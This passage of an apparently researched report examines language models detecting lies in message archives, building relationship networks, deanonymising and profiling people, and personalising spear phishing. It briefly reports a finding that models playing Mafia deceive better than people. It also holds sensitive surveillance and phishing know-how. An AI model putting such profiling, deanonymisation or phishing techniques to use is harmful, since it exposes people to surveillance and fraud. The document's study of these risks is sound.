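In most of these tests, the liars had little at stake and nobody in particular to deceive. Private messages go to a specific person who knows the sender and may act on what they read. The best-known collection of lies told under these conditions comes from Diplomacy, a game of private deals and betrayals. In 2020, Denis Peskov and colleagues published 17,289 messages from 12 games in which players marked each message they sent as truthful or not. The players marked 842, or about 5 percent, as lies. Recipients also recorded which messages they suspected were lies.

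The sender's own label is about the best ground truth available, because only the sender knows what they believed. But a player might not want to call a half-truth a lie, and having to label every message may change what people write.

Recipients were poor at detecting these lies, even though they knew the game and had a lot to lose. *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (Banerjee, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used 915 messages from one of the games, in which the recipients' F1 score for lies was 0.247. The published percentages imply that GPT-4 scored about 0.22 when given the rules, the state of the board and each conversation. It reached about 0.30 when it criticised a set of guesses by the older GPT-3 and then revised them. Its criticisms helped more than those of three tournament players. A much smaller model trained on labelled messages scored 0.318.

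Lies are rare, which makes it hard to train a program to find them. A program that calls every message truthful is right 95 percent of the time but has a macro F1 of 0.49. *PU-Lie* (Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) compared seven programs on the Diplomacy messages, and four scored 0.51 or less, little or no better than calling every message truthful. The best reached 0.60. It treated the marked lies as certain and all other messages as an unsorted mixture of lies and truths, and it assumed that 5 percent of messages were lies. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for truthful messages and for lies, so if the best program scored around 0.95 on truthful messages, it scored only about 0.25 on lies.

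### Who would gain from the proposal

Many lies in Diplomacy are offers that sound too good to be true. One player suggests a joint plan, the other rearranges their armies to carry it out, and the first attacks the territory this leaves open. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) describes CTRL-D, a method for finding such offers by working out what each player would gain or lose.

The method first turns a message into a proposal: the action â<sub>i</sub> that the sender j wants the recipient i to take, and the action â<sub>j</sub> that the sender promises in return. It compares these with a<sub>i</sub>, what the recipient would otherwise do, and a<sub>j</sub>, what the sender might do instead of keeping the promise. CICERO, an AI system from Meta that plays Diplomacy at a human level, supplies a value u for each combination of actions, which estimates how well a player will do in the rest of the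 game.

Bait measures how attractive the offer is to the recipient if the sender keeps the promise:

U<sub>1</sub> = u<sub>i</sub>(â<sub>i</sub>, â<sub>j</sub>) − u<sub>i</sub>(a<sub>i</sub>, â<sub>j</sub>).

Switch measures how much worse off the recipient will be if they do their part and the sender breaks the promise:

U<sub>2</sub> = u<sub>i</sub>(â<sub>i</sub>, â<sub>j</sub>) − u<sub>i</sub>(â<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>j</sub>).

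Edge measures how much a sender who breaks the promise gains from the recipient's having believed it:

U<sub>3</sub> = u<sub>j</sub>(â<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>j</sub>) − u<sub>j</sub>(a<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>j</sub>).

Lena's proposal that she and Omar both tell Ruth the deadline is impossible can serve as an example. Suppose the possible outcomes on Thursday are worth the following to each of them:

| Who speaks up | Value to Omar | Value to Lena |
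|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | 6 |
| Only Lena | 4 | 2 |
| Only Omar | 1 | 7 |
| Neither | 3 | 5 |

The bait is 6 − 4 = 2, which is what Omar gains by joining Lena rather than leaving her to speak alone. The switch is 6 − 1 = 5, which is what he loses if he speaks up and she stays silent. The edge is 7 − 5 = 2, which is what Lena gains by staying silent while Omar takes all the blame. All three are positive, so the offer looks like a possible trap. But the measures describe only Lena's temptation and Omar's exposure, so she may still be sincere.

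CTRL-D therefore doesn't treat positive values as proof. It feeds the three values and a numerical summary of the message's wording into a small neural network, which has learned from labelled messages which combinations tend to accompany lies.

CTRL-D flagged 20 of 1,000 test messages as lies, and 19 of those were lies. The test set contained 80 lies, so its precision was 95 percent and its recall was 24 percent. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, flagged 455 of the same messages, and 412 of those were false alarms. Its precision was 9.5 percent, hardly better than the 8 percent that random flagging would achieve.

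Llama had the state of the board and CICERO's prediction of the sender's next orders as well as the messages, so this wasn't a pure contest between weighing interests and reading tone. It could have compared what the sender said with what they were likely to do, but it often treated a harmless difference between a message and the prediction as a contradiction. A stricter version, which flagged a sender only if at least half of the promised orders differed from the predicted ones, had a precision of 14.7 percent and a recall of 6.5 percent. Llama was also small and, unlike CTRL-D, had no training on labelled lies, so a current frontier model might do much better.

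Peskov and colleagues' own program is a fairer comparison because it was also trained on labelled messages. It used the text of the conversation and the balance of power between the players, but not the value of the offer to each side. Its precision was 26.3 percent and its recall 17.1 percent, both below CTRL-D's. This is reasonable evidence that checking what people say against their interests works better than judging how they say it.

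CTRL-D's mistakes fit its design. Its only false alarm was a message to Russia from Germany, which could have gained by betraying Russia but kept its promise. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no explicit proposal for it to evaluate. A false excuse, a feigned friendship or Tom's "Not that I've heard" would also give it no proposal to evaluate.

The 95 percent precision is based on only 20 flagged messages. On a second, much larger collection of Diplomacy games, in which some of the players were copies of CICERO, precision fell to 72.7 percent. Nobody had labelled the lies in those games, so reviewers compared each flagged promise with the sender's final orders. This is a weaker test of lying, because a player who breaks a promise may have meant it at the time.

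### When lies are rare

Diplomacy rewards lying, and still only about one message in 20 was a lie. Nobody knows the rate in ordinary office email, but it may well be lower. The formula that links precision to the base rate shows how much this matters. The table applies it to CTRL-D, to Llama, and to a program that correctly identifies 74.4 percent of lies and 74.4 percent of truths:

| Share of messages that are lies | Average program | Llama 3.1 8B | CTRL-D |
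|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 74% | 55% | 99% |
| 5 percent | 13% | 6% | 92% |
| 1 percent | 3% | 1% | 69% |

With 1,000 lies among 100,000 messages, the average program would flag 744 of the lies along with about 25,000 honest messages. CTRL-D would flag about 240 lies and 110 honest messages. The CTRL-D estimate is fragile because it depends on a single false alarm in the test. If there had been five, about 31 percent of the messages it flagged among these 100,000 would be lies.

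Loconte and colleagues found that existing programs perform poorly on uneven data. When nine in ten statements were of one kind, the predicted accuracy was 83.6 percent, lower than the 90 percent achievable by always giving the more common answer.

False alarms also accumulate as a person sends more messages. CTRL-D wrongly flagged one in 920 honest messages. If its mistakes were independent, an employee who sent 1,000 honest messages would have a 66 percent chance of at least one false flag. A company that investigated everyone with a flagged message would soon be investigating most of its staff.

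Having a person check the flags may not solve this. Loconte and colleagues cite experiments in which people who could overrule an accurate program made its results worse, and others in which people trusted a program too much. The programs are also easy to mislead. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) reports that a classifier with 78 percent accuracy became unreliable once people or a language model reworded the statements.

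### Lies that span many messages

Judging one statement at a time leaves out much of what people use to catch liars. According to truth-default theory, the two best ways to detect lies are evidence and confessions, and Markowitz and Levine point out that their experiment ruled out both. Someone with a whole corpus of messages may have either.

Other messages could show whether Tom was lying to Ruth, though no analysis of the wording of his answer will. Lena had sent him her plan 24 minutes before he answered, and if the chat app recorded that he opened it, his answer was probably false. If he also wrote to his wife that evening that he had covered for Lena, little doubt would remain. A model could find these messages without any theory of how liars write, but it would still have to rule out innocent explanations, such as Tom opening Lena's message without reading it properly.

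The party game Mafia provides a limited test of whether more conversation helps. A few players secretly belong to the mafia and eliminate someone each night. Each day, the whole group discusses who the mafia are and votes one player out. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) gave GPT-4 Turbo the daytime transcripts of 28 games between people, with the players' roles removed, and asked it to name the two mafia members. It named at least one in 58.6 percent of cases and both in 12.6 percent, compared with 40.3 and 2.6 percent expected from random guessing.

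GPT-4 Turbo named at least one mafia member in 46.4 percent of games after reading the first day and 73.9 percent after reading up to the third. Some of this improvement came from the rules rather than from noticing lies. The mafia's night-time victims can't belong to the mafia, so someone who excluded two victims and guessed at random would name at least one mafia member about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo's explanations also cited the votes players had received, so it was partly repeating the group's suspicions. In games between copies of GPT-4o, it named at least one mafia member only 52.3 percent of the time. Kao and colleagues take this as a sign that language models deceive better than people do, although random guessing would also score slightly lower in those games.

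Another approach is to list people's promises and check whether they kept them. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) did this for games between language models, using GPT-4o to identify the promises. On 50 messages, three runs of GPT-4o at different randomness settings agreed 84 percent of the time. After correcting for chance, the agreement was only 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Identifying promises is therefore a source of error, separate from the question of whether the speaker meant them.

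No published test appears to measure how well the strongest models of late 2026 find lies in a long record of real messages, or how often they mistake a change of mind for a lie. The newest models tested on human lies are Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which were given one statement or interview at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate of the four models in that experiment. It was also the most likely to classify people as truthful, which by itself raises accuracy when most statements are true.

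## What changes when a model reads a whole archive of messages?

A model that reads a whole archive can settle questions that a single conversation leaves open, such as whether Tom lied to Ruth. It can also combine facts that reveal little separately, and describe relationships between people who never wrote to each other. But the resulting network consists of thousands of small guesses, with later ones building on earlier ones.

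### Working out who is who

The first step is to decide which names and addresses belong to the same person. Ruth may appear under a work address, a private address, "R." and "the boss", while the company may employ two Omars. If a program splits Ruth into three people, each looks less important than she is. If it merges the two Omars, the combined Omar seems to connect unrelated departments.

Many scientists share a surname and initials, so studies of scientific collaboration have measured the effect of such merging. *Distortive Effects of Initial-Based Name Disambiguation on Measurements of Large-Scale Coauthorship Networks* (2015) found that matching authors by initials barely changed the number of ties but raised the network's density, the share of possible ties that exist, by 15 to 48 percent on average, depending on the matching rule. According to *Resolving Author Name Homonymy to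 Improve Resolution of Structures in Co-author Networks* (2011), shared names cause the most trouble for authors who appear to link separate groups. An investigator studying a criminal or political network would look first at people in that position.

Language models also add people who don't exist. Cai and O'Connor (2025), in *Understanding the Effect of Knowledge Graph Extraction Error on Downstream Graph Analyses*, had seven models extract club memberships from scanned high-society directories and compared the results with hand-checked networks. Most false ties came from misspelt names, two names run together, or a nearby name mistaken for the right one, and 4 percent or less were pure invention. The weakest model, Llama 8B, more than doubled the number of people and clubs in one directory, while a Claude Sonnet model was within about 6 percent of the true number every time. When a model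 extracted the ties accurately enough, most measures of the network's overall shape were nearly right.

In *Creating and understanding email communication networks to aid digital forensic investigations*, McCarrin, Green and Gera (2018) point out that a seized hard drive can hold tens of thousands of email addresses that its owner has never written to, because they came with software, manuals and security certificates.

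### Linking accounts

Some people use separate accounts so that nobody will connect them. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can connect such accounts in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed names and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, which were in a pool with about 89,000 others. A model summarised what each account revealed about its owner, and a search picked the 100 accounts most similar to each LinkedIn profile. Stronger models then chose one of the 100 or declined to answer.

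When set so that 99 percent of its answers were right, this method found 45.1 percent of the accounts. The similarity search alone found 4.4 percent, and an older technique that compares fixed attributes, such as employers and cities, found 0.1 percent. In a separate test, an agent with web access tried to name 338 Hacker News users. It named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for the rest.

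Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these people were easier targets than most because they had publicly linked their own accounts. How much people write also matters. The team split each Reddit user's posts about films into two profiles and tried to match them. At 90 percent precision, it matched 48.1 percent of users who mentioned at least ten of the same films in both profiles, but only 3.1 percent of those with one film in common.

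A company's archive may contain only a few hundred candidates, which should make matching easier. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90 percent precision was 68.3 percent with 1,000 candidates and 55.2 percent with 89,000. However, every target in that test had a match, as in the test on coded phone records. An investigator looking for the author of an anonymous letter can't assume that the author is among the candidates.

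### Profiles from scattered remarks

Once a program has grouped a person's messages, it can build a profile from them. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called AutoProfiler that divides this job among four copies of a model. One plans the work, one fetches posts in batches of ten, one extracts personal details along with the evidence for them, and one merges these with earlier findings and resolves contradictions. The researchers tested it on tweets by academics and doctoral students, after masking names, places and organisations. With GPT-5, about 90 percent of the details it inferred were correct.

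AutoProfiler's accuracy also fell only slightly when Du and colleagues replaced a tenth of each invented user's comments with other people's. Merging the messages of two people named Omar is a harder case, because half the messages could belong to the wrong Omar, and the resulting errors would all describe that one other person.

An archive's owner can fill gaps from public sources. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that searches the web for a person, starting with little more than a name and an employer or university. Its profiles were over 90 percent accurate, and each took under ten minutes and cost less than $3. They also show how an agent could identify an anonymous student who posts a masked acceptance email for a "first paper" and later mentions the food near campus. The post displays the student's city, which has only one university, and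 the conference publishes its list of accepted papers.

Jobs, ages and home towns are easier to verify than loyalty, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the same systems would judge whether Omar is about to betray someone.

### From remarks to ties

To build the network, a model turns passages into claims such as "Omar reports to Ruth", ideally with a date and a pointer to the message. *LINK-KG* (2025), which maps human smuggling networks from legal documents, has the model list people, places and routes one type at a time before it looks for relationships. A model that extracts everything at once tends to miss some names and mislabel others.

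Ordinary messages are easy to misread. If Omar jokingly calls Lena his "work wife", a careless program records them as married. Email replies often include the message they answer, so if Tom replies to Lena's complaint about Ruth, a program could attribute the complaint to him. And if Lena mentions a rumour that Ruth is seeing the client, her message is evidence that she heard or invented the rumour, which is weaker than evidence of an affair.

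Models can also miss ties. *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models* (2026) used a GPT model to find links between companies on web pages. The model reported few false links, but it had more trouble detecting links than classifying them. Cai and O'Connor's models, by contrast, produced more false ties than missed ones, so an error rate from one kind of text may not apply to another.

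Combining claims from different years can leave outdated relationships in the network. Lena's former husband remains listed as her husband unless the program detects the divorce. Rules about how much contact makes a close tie can also fail for unusual people. Di Cursi and colleagues found this in Jmail, the email archive of Jeffrey Epstein, the financier who died in prison in 2019 while facing sex-trafficking charges. Epstein averaged about 22 messages a day, compared with fewer than one for the main Enron users. The standard thresholds didn't work for his emails, and clear inner and outer circles appeared only after the researchers rescaled the thresholds.

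No archive contains everything. The Economist's analysis of the same emails, which FlowingData (2026) quotes, found that Epstein wrote to Bill Gates often and received few replies, although the two met several times. Anyone with only the emails would underestimate their contact. Recordings can fill some gaps, though a conversation over lunch usually leaves no record. When Carlini and colleagues gave a model audio files from Enron, it identified evidence of business manipulation in them.

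### Answering questions about the network

A model can combine known relationships to infer ones that no message states. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave 11 open models facts such as "Alice's daughter is Beth" and "Beth's daughter is Carol", then asked how Alice and Carol are related. The tests covered 14 kinds of relationship, including family ties and age order. Models with more than about ten billion parameters (their adjustable numbers) could usually work out the unstated relationship. They could still do so when random three-letter strings replaced the names, so they weren't relying on familiar families.

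The models mostly stored each link separately and combined links only when a question required it. If one of those links is false, a model can reason correctly and still infer a grandmother who doesn't exist. The test also used only two clear statements at a time, and it covered kinship, which follows strict rules. Alliances don't, since a person may not be allied with a friend's ally.

Large networks are harder for models to reason about. In *Language-encoded network topology enables large language models to reason about complex networks*, Utsha, Mostafa and colleagues (2026) asked two small models questions such as which of six network members would cause the most disruption if removed. Their main test used a network of 3,384 yeast proteins with 43,030 links, though they also tested social networks. The models answered 40.1 percent of questions correctly when they received the relevant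 part of the network as a list of links, compared with 47.3 percent when they received no network at all.

The researchers then used standard algorithms to find each protein's role, such as a hub with many links or a connector between communities, and described these roles in words. This raised the score to 75.6 percent. Some of the gain came from the descriptions being shorter, since nearly a third of the link lists were too long for the models to process. But on questions where both versions fit, the descriptions still scored 75.0 percent, compared with 53.1 percent for the lists.

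The algorithms had done much of the reasoning in advance. In one comparison, adding a statement of what would happen if a protein disappeared raised accuracy from 68.8 to 82.7 percent. This division of labour is sensible, and a stronger model could probably write and run the network program itself. But the researchers scored answers against the network they supplied, so if a social network contained many false ties, an answer scored as correct could still be wrong about the people in it.

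### The Epstein files

The best-documented use of these methods on a real archive is at The New York Times. On January 30, 2026, the US Department of Justice released about three million pages on Epstein, along with 1.1 million emails by the newspaper's count. *Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes the search tool the newspaper built. A language model turns a reporter's question into database queries, runs them on the files, the newspaper's own archive and a list of outside headlines, and writes a report that cites the documents.

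By mid-June, more than 100 journalists had asked the tool 4,500 questions. Some asked for the network around a name, a timeline of contact between two people, or examples of coded language. One request was to identify the author of an anonymous document from its style. At least 20 of roughly 60 detailed reports contributed to published stories.

This figure doesn't measure accuracy, because an editor may drop a true story for other reasons. The newspaper told its reporters not to trust the tool's statistical claims and to check every finding against the documents. Nguyen and colleagues write that many of the questions that never became stories concerned living people and unproven allegations, and that most leads failed when checked.

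The team did measure one component, which looks for duplicate pages by comparing their text and appearance. Official releases often include the same page several times, and a program that counts each copy separately will count repetition as confirmation. On a sample of 400 pairs, weighted to represent the whole release, the component found 86% of the duplicates, but only 28% of the pairs it flagged were duplicates. Many of the wrongly matched pages shared a form or were the same page with different redactions. A sample query that the team published leaves out flagged pages, so a false match could hide a separate document from a reporter.

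Members of the public have also built relationship maps. beSpacific's *Welcome to the Epstein Document Network Explorer* presents one that language models extracted from emails released by a congressional committee. The map's makers warn that it probably contains errors and omissions, and they let users open the source document for each tie. Neither they nor The New York Times appears to have published an error rate for ties.

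Editors who spoke to the Reuters Institute in February 2026 were cautious about AI. George Zornick of the Guardian said it could misread context or overstate someone's connection to Epstein, and that reporters should use it only as a starting point. People still found important material without AI. One of the BBC's biggest stories began with a listener who had searched the files for initials, shortened names and places.

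### What reading a million messages costs

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. The costs that Du and colleagues published for AutoProfiler with GPT-4 fit prices of $5 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. At those prices, having the model read a million emails averaging 250 tokens each, and write 25 tokens of notes on each one, would cost 250 × $5 + 25 × $15 = $1,625.

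Careful profiling costs far more than a simple search for passwords and card numbers, such as the one whose cost Carlini and colleagues estimated for the Enron emails, because the model keeps rereading its instructions, the messages and its own notes. AutoProfiler read about 35 tokens for every word in the tweets it profiled. It cost $0.59 per person for an average of 123 tweets, or about $4,800 per million tweets.

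Prices differ widely between models, and Du and colleagues note that newer or locally run models could be cheaper than GPT-4. More recently, Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 for each profile their web agent investigated. At that rate, investigating a company of 150 people would cost $150 to $600.

Someone with suitable hardware doesn't have to pay an AI company. *FUBU-EPSTEIN* (2026) describes how researchers used a small open model on eight graphics processors to label nearly 14 million public tweets about the Epstein case for sentiment, toxicity and other qualities. A government or company that did the same with private messages could keep them on its own machines, where no AI provider could see them or refuse the job.

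### How false ties multiply

The number of possible ties grows much faster than the number of people. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 150 people form 11,175. Suppose 2 percent of these pairs, about 224, have a tie that an investigator is looking for, such as a secret alliance. A model with 90 percent recall and a 5 percent false-alarm rate would find about 201 of them. It would also falsely report such a tie in about 548 of the other 10,951 pairs.

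Only 27 percent of the ties in the resulting network would be real, and the average person would appear to have ten allies instead of three. A connection through a third person would be even less reliable because it depends on two reported ties. If the errors are independent, the chance that both ties are real is about 7 percent.

The contact log can remove many of these errors. Suppose 1,000 of the pairs ever wrote to each other, and all the real allies are among them. If the model judges only those pairs, it still finds 201 real ties but reports only about 39 false ones, and precision rises to 84 percent. However, this approach rules out any allies who were careful enough to talk only in person.

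The calculation counts false ties but doesn't measure how much they distort the network's shape. Cai and O'Connor tried to simulate their models' errors, but even the more realistic simulations exaggerated the distortion at least fourfold. Real errors follow patterns, which can make some less harmful to the network's overall shape and others harder to remove.

### When corroboration works

An archive usually contains more than one message about an important relationship, so an investigator can divide the messages into batches, have the model judge each one, and accept only ties that it reports in more than one batch. With two batches and independent errors, a 5 percent false-positive rate would fall to 0.25 percent (0.05 × 0.05), and a 90 percent detection rate would fall to 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9).

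Errors often aren't independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges accept the same false claim. If both have a false-alarm rate of f, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is

f<sup>2</sup> + ρf(1 − f).

A correlation of 0 means the errors are independent, and 1 means both judges always make the same errors. The table applies this to the 150 people, with the same correlation assumed for missed ties.

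| Rule for accepting a tie | Real ties | False ties | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One batch | 201 | 548 | 27% |
| Both of two batches, independent errors | 181 | 27 | 87% |
| At least two of three batches, independent errors | 217 | 79 | 73% |
| Both of two batches, correlation of 0.25 | 186 | 157 | 54% |
| Both of two batches, identical errors | 201 | 548 | 27% |

Accepting ties that appear in at least two of three batches finds more real ties and fewer false ones than using one batch. But even a modest correlation between batches removes much of the benefit of adding a second. A correlation of 0.25 is realistic for different models judging the same claims, as Gorbett and colleagues measured that average for the written answers of pairs of open models. Two batches judged by the same model could easily have a higher correlation, because a model that mistakes friendly teasing for hostility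 in one batch will probably do so in the other.

Using models from different families only slightly reduces how often they accept the same false claim. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36), but they accepted the same false claim almost as often (8.9 percent of the time compared with 9.8 percent).

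Larger panels can have the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models are more likely to agree when both are wrong. As models improve, a second model may therefore be less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

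Messages can also share an error, in which case a larger archive makes the model more confident without making it more accurate. Ten people who forward the same rumour provide only one piece of evidence, as do ten copies of a page. If a program treats the two Omars as one person, every message about the second seems to confirm something false about the first.

Contradictions reveal some shared errors even when nobody knows the right answer. An investigator can ask two models separately whether Ruth outranks Omar and whether Omar outranks Ruth. If both models say yes to both questions, they must share a mistake. After correcting for models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that this kind of check exposed between 30 and 78 percent of the shared errors in written answers, depending on the test. The check can't expose the error if both models consistently say that Omar outranks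 Ruth when she actually outranks him.

Evidence with a different origin is more useful. Reporters working on the Epstein files might check a meeting mentioned in an email against flight logs, which don't depend on what the email's writer believed or on how a model read the message. For Lena and Omar, a record of who spoke up on Thursday would be better evidence of an alliance than ten more messages quoting the first.

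## Does knowing someone's relationships make manipulation work better?

Someone who obtained the invented office's messages could use them against its staff. Omar would probably answer an email that seemed to come from Lena. A competitor looking for an informant might approach Omar because he says he has stopped caring what happens to the company. Anyone who threatened to tell Ruth about the plan for Thursday would have some power over Lena.

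Posing as a trusted contact works very well. In the best-known experiment, students were more than four times as likely to give away a password when the request seemed to come from a friend. There is much less evidence on whether knowing people's relationships helps in choosing whom to approach, and almost none on how well secrets and quarrels work as leverage.

### Messages that seem to come from a friend

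Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get people to reveal passwords or other sensitive information, and spear phishing tailors those messages to a particular person. In *Social Phishing* (2005), Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues tested how much more effective phishing is when the message appears to come from a friend. They collected friendships from public social network pages and sent Indiana University students emails that appeared to come from one of their friends. A comparison group got the same message from an invented stranger with a university email address. Both emails linked to a page outside the university that asked for the student's university password.

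When the message seemed to come from a friend, 349 of 487 students (72 percent) entered a valid password, compared with 15 of 94 (16 percent) when it came from a stranger. Because of a programming error, another 260 students got a message that seemed to come from themselves, and 53 percent of them still entered their password.

The message was the same in both main groups, so the difference must come from the apparent sender. The researchers knew only who was friends with whom, not how close they were or what they wrote to each other. The experiment shows the value of knowing that two people are friends, but not whether reading their messages would add anything. The researchers also picked students who revealed a lot about themselves online, and these students may have been less careful than others.

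Many participants assumed the researchers had broken into their email, because they couldn't see how else anyone would know their friends. Nobody who commented on the project's blog admitted to having been fooled, so surveys that ask people whether they have fallen for phishing probably underestimate how often it happens. Jagatic and colleagues thought digitally signed email would have warned many of the students. The phishing page would also have to be taken down quickly, since 70 percent of the successful logins came in the first 12 hours.

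### Automated spear phishing

Tailoring a message used to take a person's time. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested, on 101 participants, a tool that researched its targets and wrote to them without human help. Of those who got the tool's emails, 54 percent clicked the link, the same share as for emails by human experts. The share was 56 percent when a person assisted the tool and 12 percent for arbitrary phishing emails. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) add in the journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, that the tool's profiles of its targets were accurate in 88 percent of cases.

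With about 25 people in each group, the true rate for the automated emails could easily be 20 percentage points higher or lower than the measured rate. The experiment also can't show how much the personal details contributed, because the arbitrary emails may have been worse in other ways.

A much larger trial found a smaller effect. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent test emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. Small open models searched the web for each person's email address, wrote a profile and composed an email, at a cost of about three cents. Recipients clicked on 10.4 percent of the personalised emails that arrived (the published figure of 10.0 percent also counts emails that never arrived). The click rate was 3.7 percent for generic emails written by a model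 and 4.1 percent for those written by a person.

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost triples the click rate. That estimate is probably too high, because most of the people who got generic emails had no public information online, while everyone who got a personalised email did. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information. About 6 percent of them clicked on average, with subgroups ranging from 3.3 to 7.6 percent. The click rate for personalised emails was less than twice that average.

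More information didn't make the emails more effective. People with the longest profiles clicked 6.3 percent of the time, about half as often as the others. These people may be more careful, or the models may have used long profiles badly, since emails based on long profiles reused slightly less of the information. A human expert with the same information, who spent seven minutes per person, got clicks from 24 of 99 people, so better models might get more out of the same facts. However, all of these emails were written as if from invented outsiders, such as conference organisers, rather than from somebody the target knew.

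In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing relationships. They asked 180 American workers about their jobs, then had GPT-4o write each of them phishing emails using increasing amounts of this information. The participants knew the emails were fake and chose what they would do with each one.

| Information given to the model | Share who said they would open the link |
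|---|---|
| Employer | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 36.4% |
| Also job responsibilities | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker's name and a shared project | 43.0% |

Information about job responsibilities did not raise the click rate, while information about the coworker and the project together raised it by nearly seven percentage points. The 300 emails that mentioned the coworker had the highest click rate, 47.3 percent. The published figures imply a rate of only about 21 percent for the other 58 emails written with the same information. But the model chose when to mention the coworker, so those 58 emails may have differed in other ways. None of the emails was written as if it came from the coworker.

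The participants' explanations show how personal details can backfire. One participant became suspicious of a message about lesson plans because they didn't write any. Others expected a colleague to use Microsoft Teams or the phone, and 58 of the 62 comments about the choice of channel were negative. Someone who relied on a network full of false ties would make many such mistakes. But the more detailed emails were also less likely to be reported, and companies depend on reports to warn everyone else. Among people who wouldn't have opened the link, the share who would have reported the email fell from 37 percent for the least detailed version to 28 percent for the most detailed.

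*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), a study based on public social media posts, supports the same conclusion. The more personal an AI-written email seemed to participants, the less suspicious they found it, with a correlation of −0.49 across 35 emails.

Criminals and spies already pose as plausible contacts. Stan (2026) reports in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* that the security company Proofpoint found a group aligned with China was trying to get the passwords of people who work on AI policy. Its members pretended to be an Anthropic employee and a former White House official. Choosing those identities requires some knowledge of whom policy experts would answer, but not access to private messages.

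BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where Czybik works, recommends that security training include personalised examples. It also advises organisations to assume that some accounts will be compromised and to limit the damage in advance.

### Which relationships are easiest to exploit

Access to a real account gives an attacker a trusted name and a history of messages. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?*, Miao, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated this with Enron's emails. Language models played the employees, and an attacker controlled some of their accounts. The researchers had warned the simulated recipients about phishing.

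The score in the table is roughly the chance that a recipient would find a random phishing email more suspicious than a random genuine one. A score of 1 means perfect detection, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Who the phishing email went to | Detection score |
|---|---|
| A random employee | 0.81 |
| The account owner's most frequent contact | 0.73 |
| A teammate | 0.62 |
| The account owner's direct report | 0.56 |
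| A liaison in another department | 0.52 |
| A report's own subordinate | 0.46 |

Frequent contacts were easier to fool than random employees, but people lower in the hierarchy were easier still. Miao and colleagues suggest that liaisons did badly because departments do communicate by formal email, whereas close teammates would use other channels. If so, the type of tie matters more than its strength, and call and email counts alone would be a poor guide to who is easy to fool.

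The simulation is weak evidence about people, because language models may defer to a manager more or less readily than employees do. The experiment also selected pairs by their roles, so it doesn't show whether an attacker could infer those roles from the emails. The tests on films and on Microsoft's email suggest that authority is one of the harder things to infer.

### Choosing whom to approach

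Research on choosing people by their position in a network mostly concerns good causes. Kim, Hwong and colleagues (2015), in *Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change*, introduced multivitamins and a water treatment in 32 Honduran villages through a few people in each. In some villages they started with the people most often named as contacts, and this worked no better than starting with random villagers. Starting with friends named by random villagers, which doesn't require a map of the network, raised multivitamin uptake by about 12 percent but made no clear difference for the water treatment.

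A map of relationships may be even less useful when it is easy to approach people. Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi, in *Just a Few Seeds More*, showed mathematically that for many kinds of spreading, starting with a slightly larger group of people chosen at random works about as well as finding the best people to start with. Someone spreading a rumour could tell a few more people instead of working out whom to tell.

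A spy can't do this, because each approach risks exposure. Suppose only 15 percent of the employees a model lists as disloyal really are, as in the earlier example of a company with 10,000 employees. If each loyal person has a one in ten chance of reporting an approach, a recruiter who approaches ten people on the list has a 59 percent chance of being reported at least once. A model that judges loyalty badly could therefore leave a covert recruiter worse off than having no model.

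A spy may care more about access than loyalty, and access is easier to infer. If Tom is the only person in his office who deals with Nadia, who works for a client, someone who wanted the client's plans would choose Tom regardless of how he felt about his employer.

Security experts say AI already helps with this kind of work. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект спростив шпигунство за керівниками технологічних компаній* (2026), an article in Ukrainian, summarises a November 2026 report by the technology news site TechCrunch on attempts to cultivate technology executives. The targets include board members, personal assistants and ordinary engineers as well as chief executives. Agents often pose as investors, big customers, recruiters or industry advisers. They tend to build a friendship rather than a romance, since friendship arouses less suspicion. AI makes it easier to compile a file on the target,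 invent a convincing identity and fake voice messages, but real emotional attachment remains the main source of influence.

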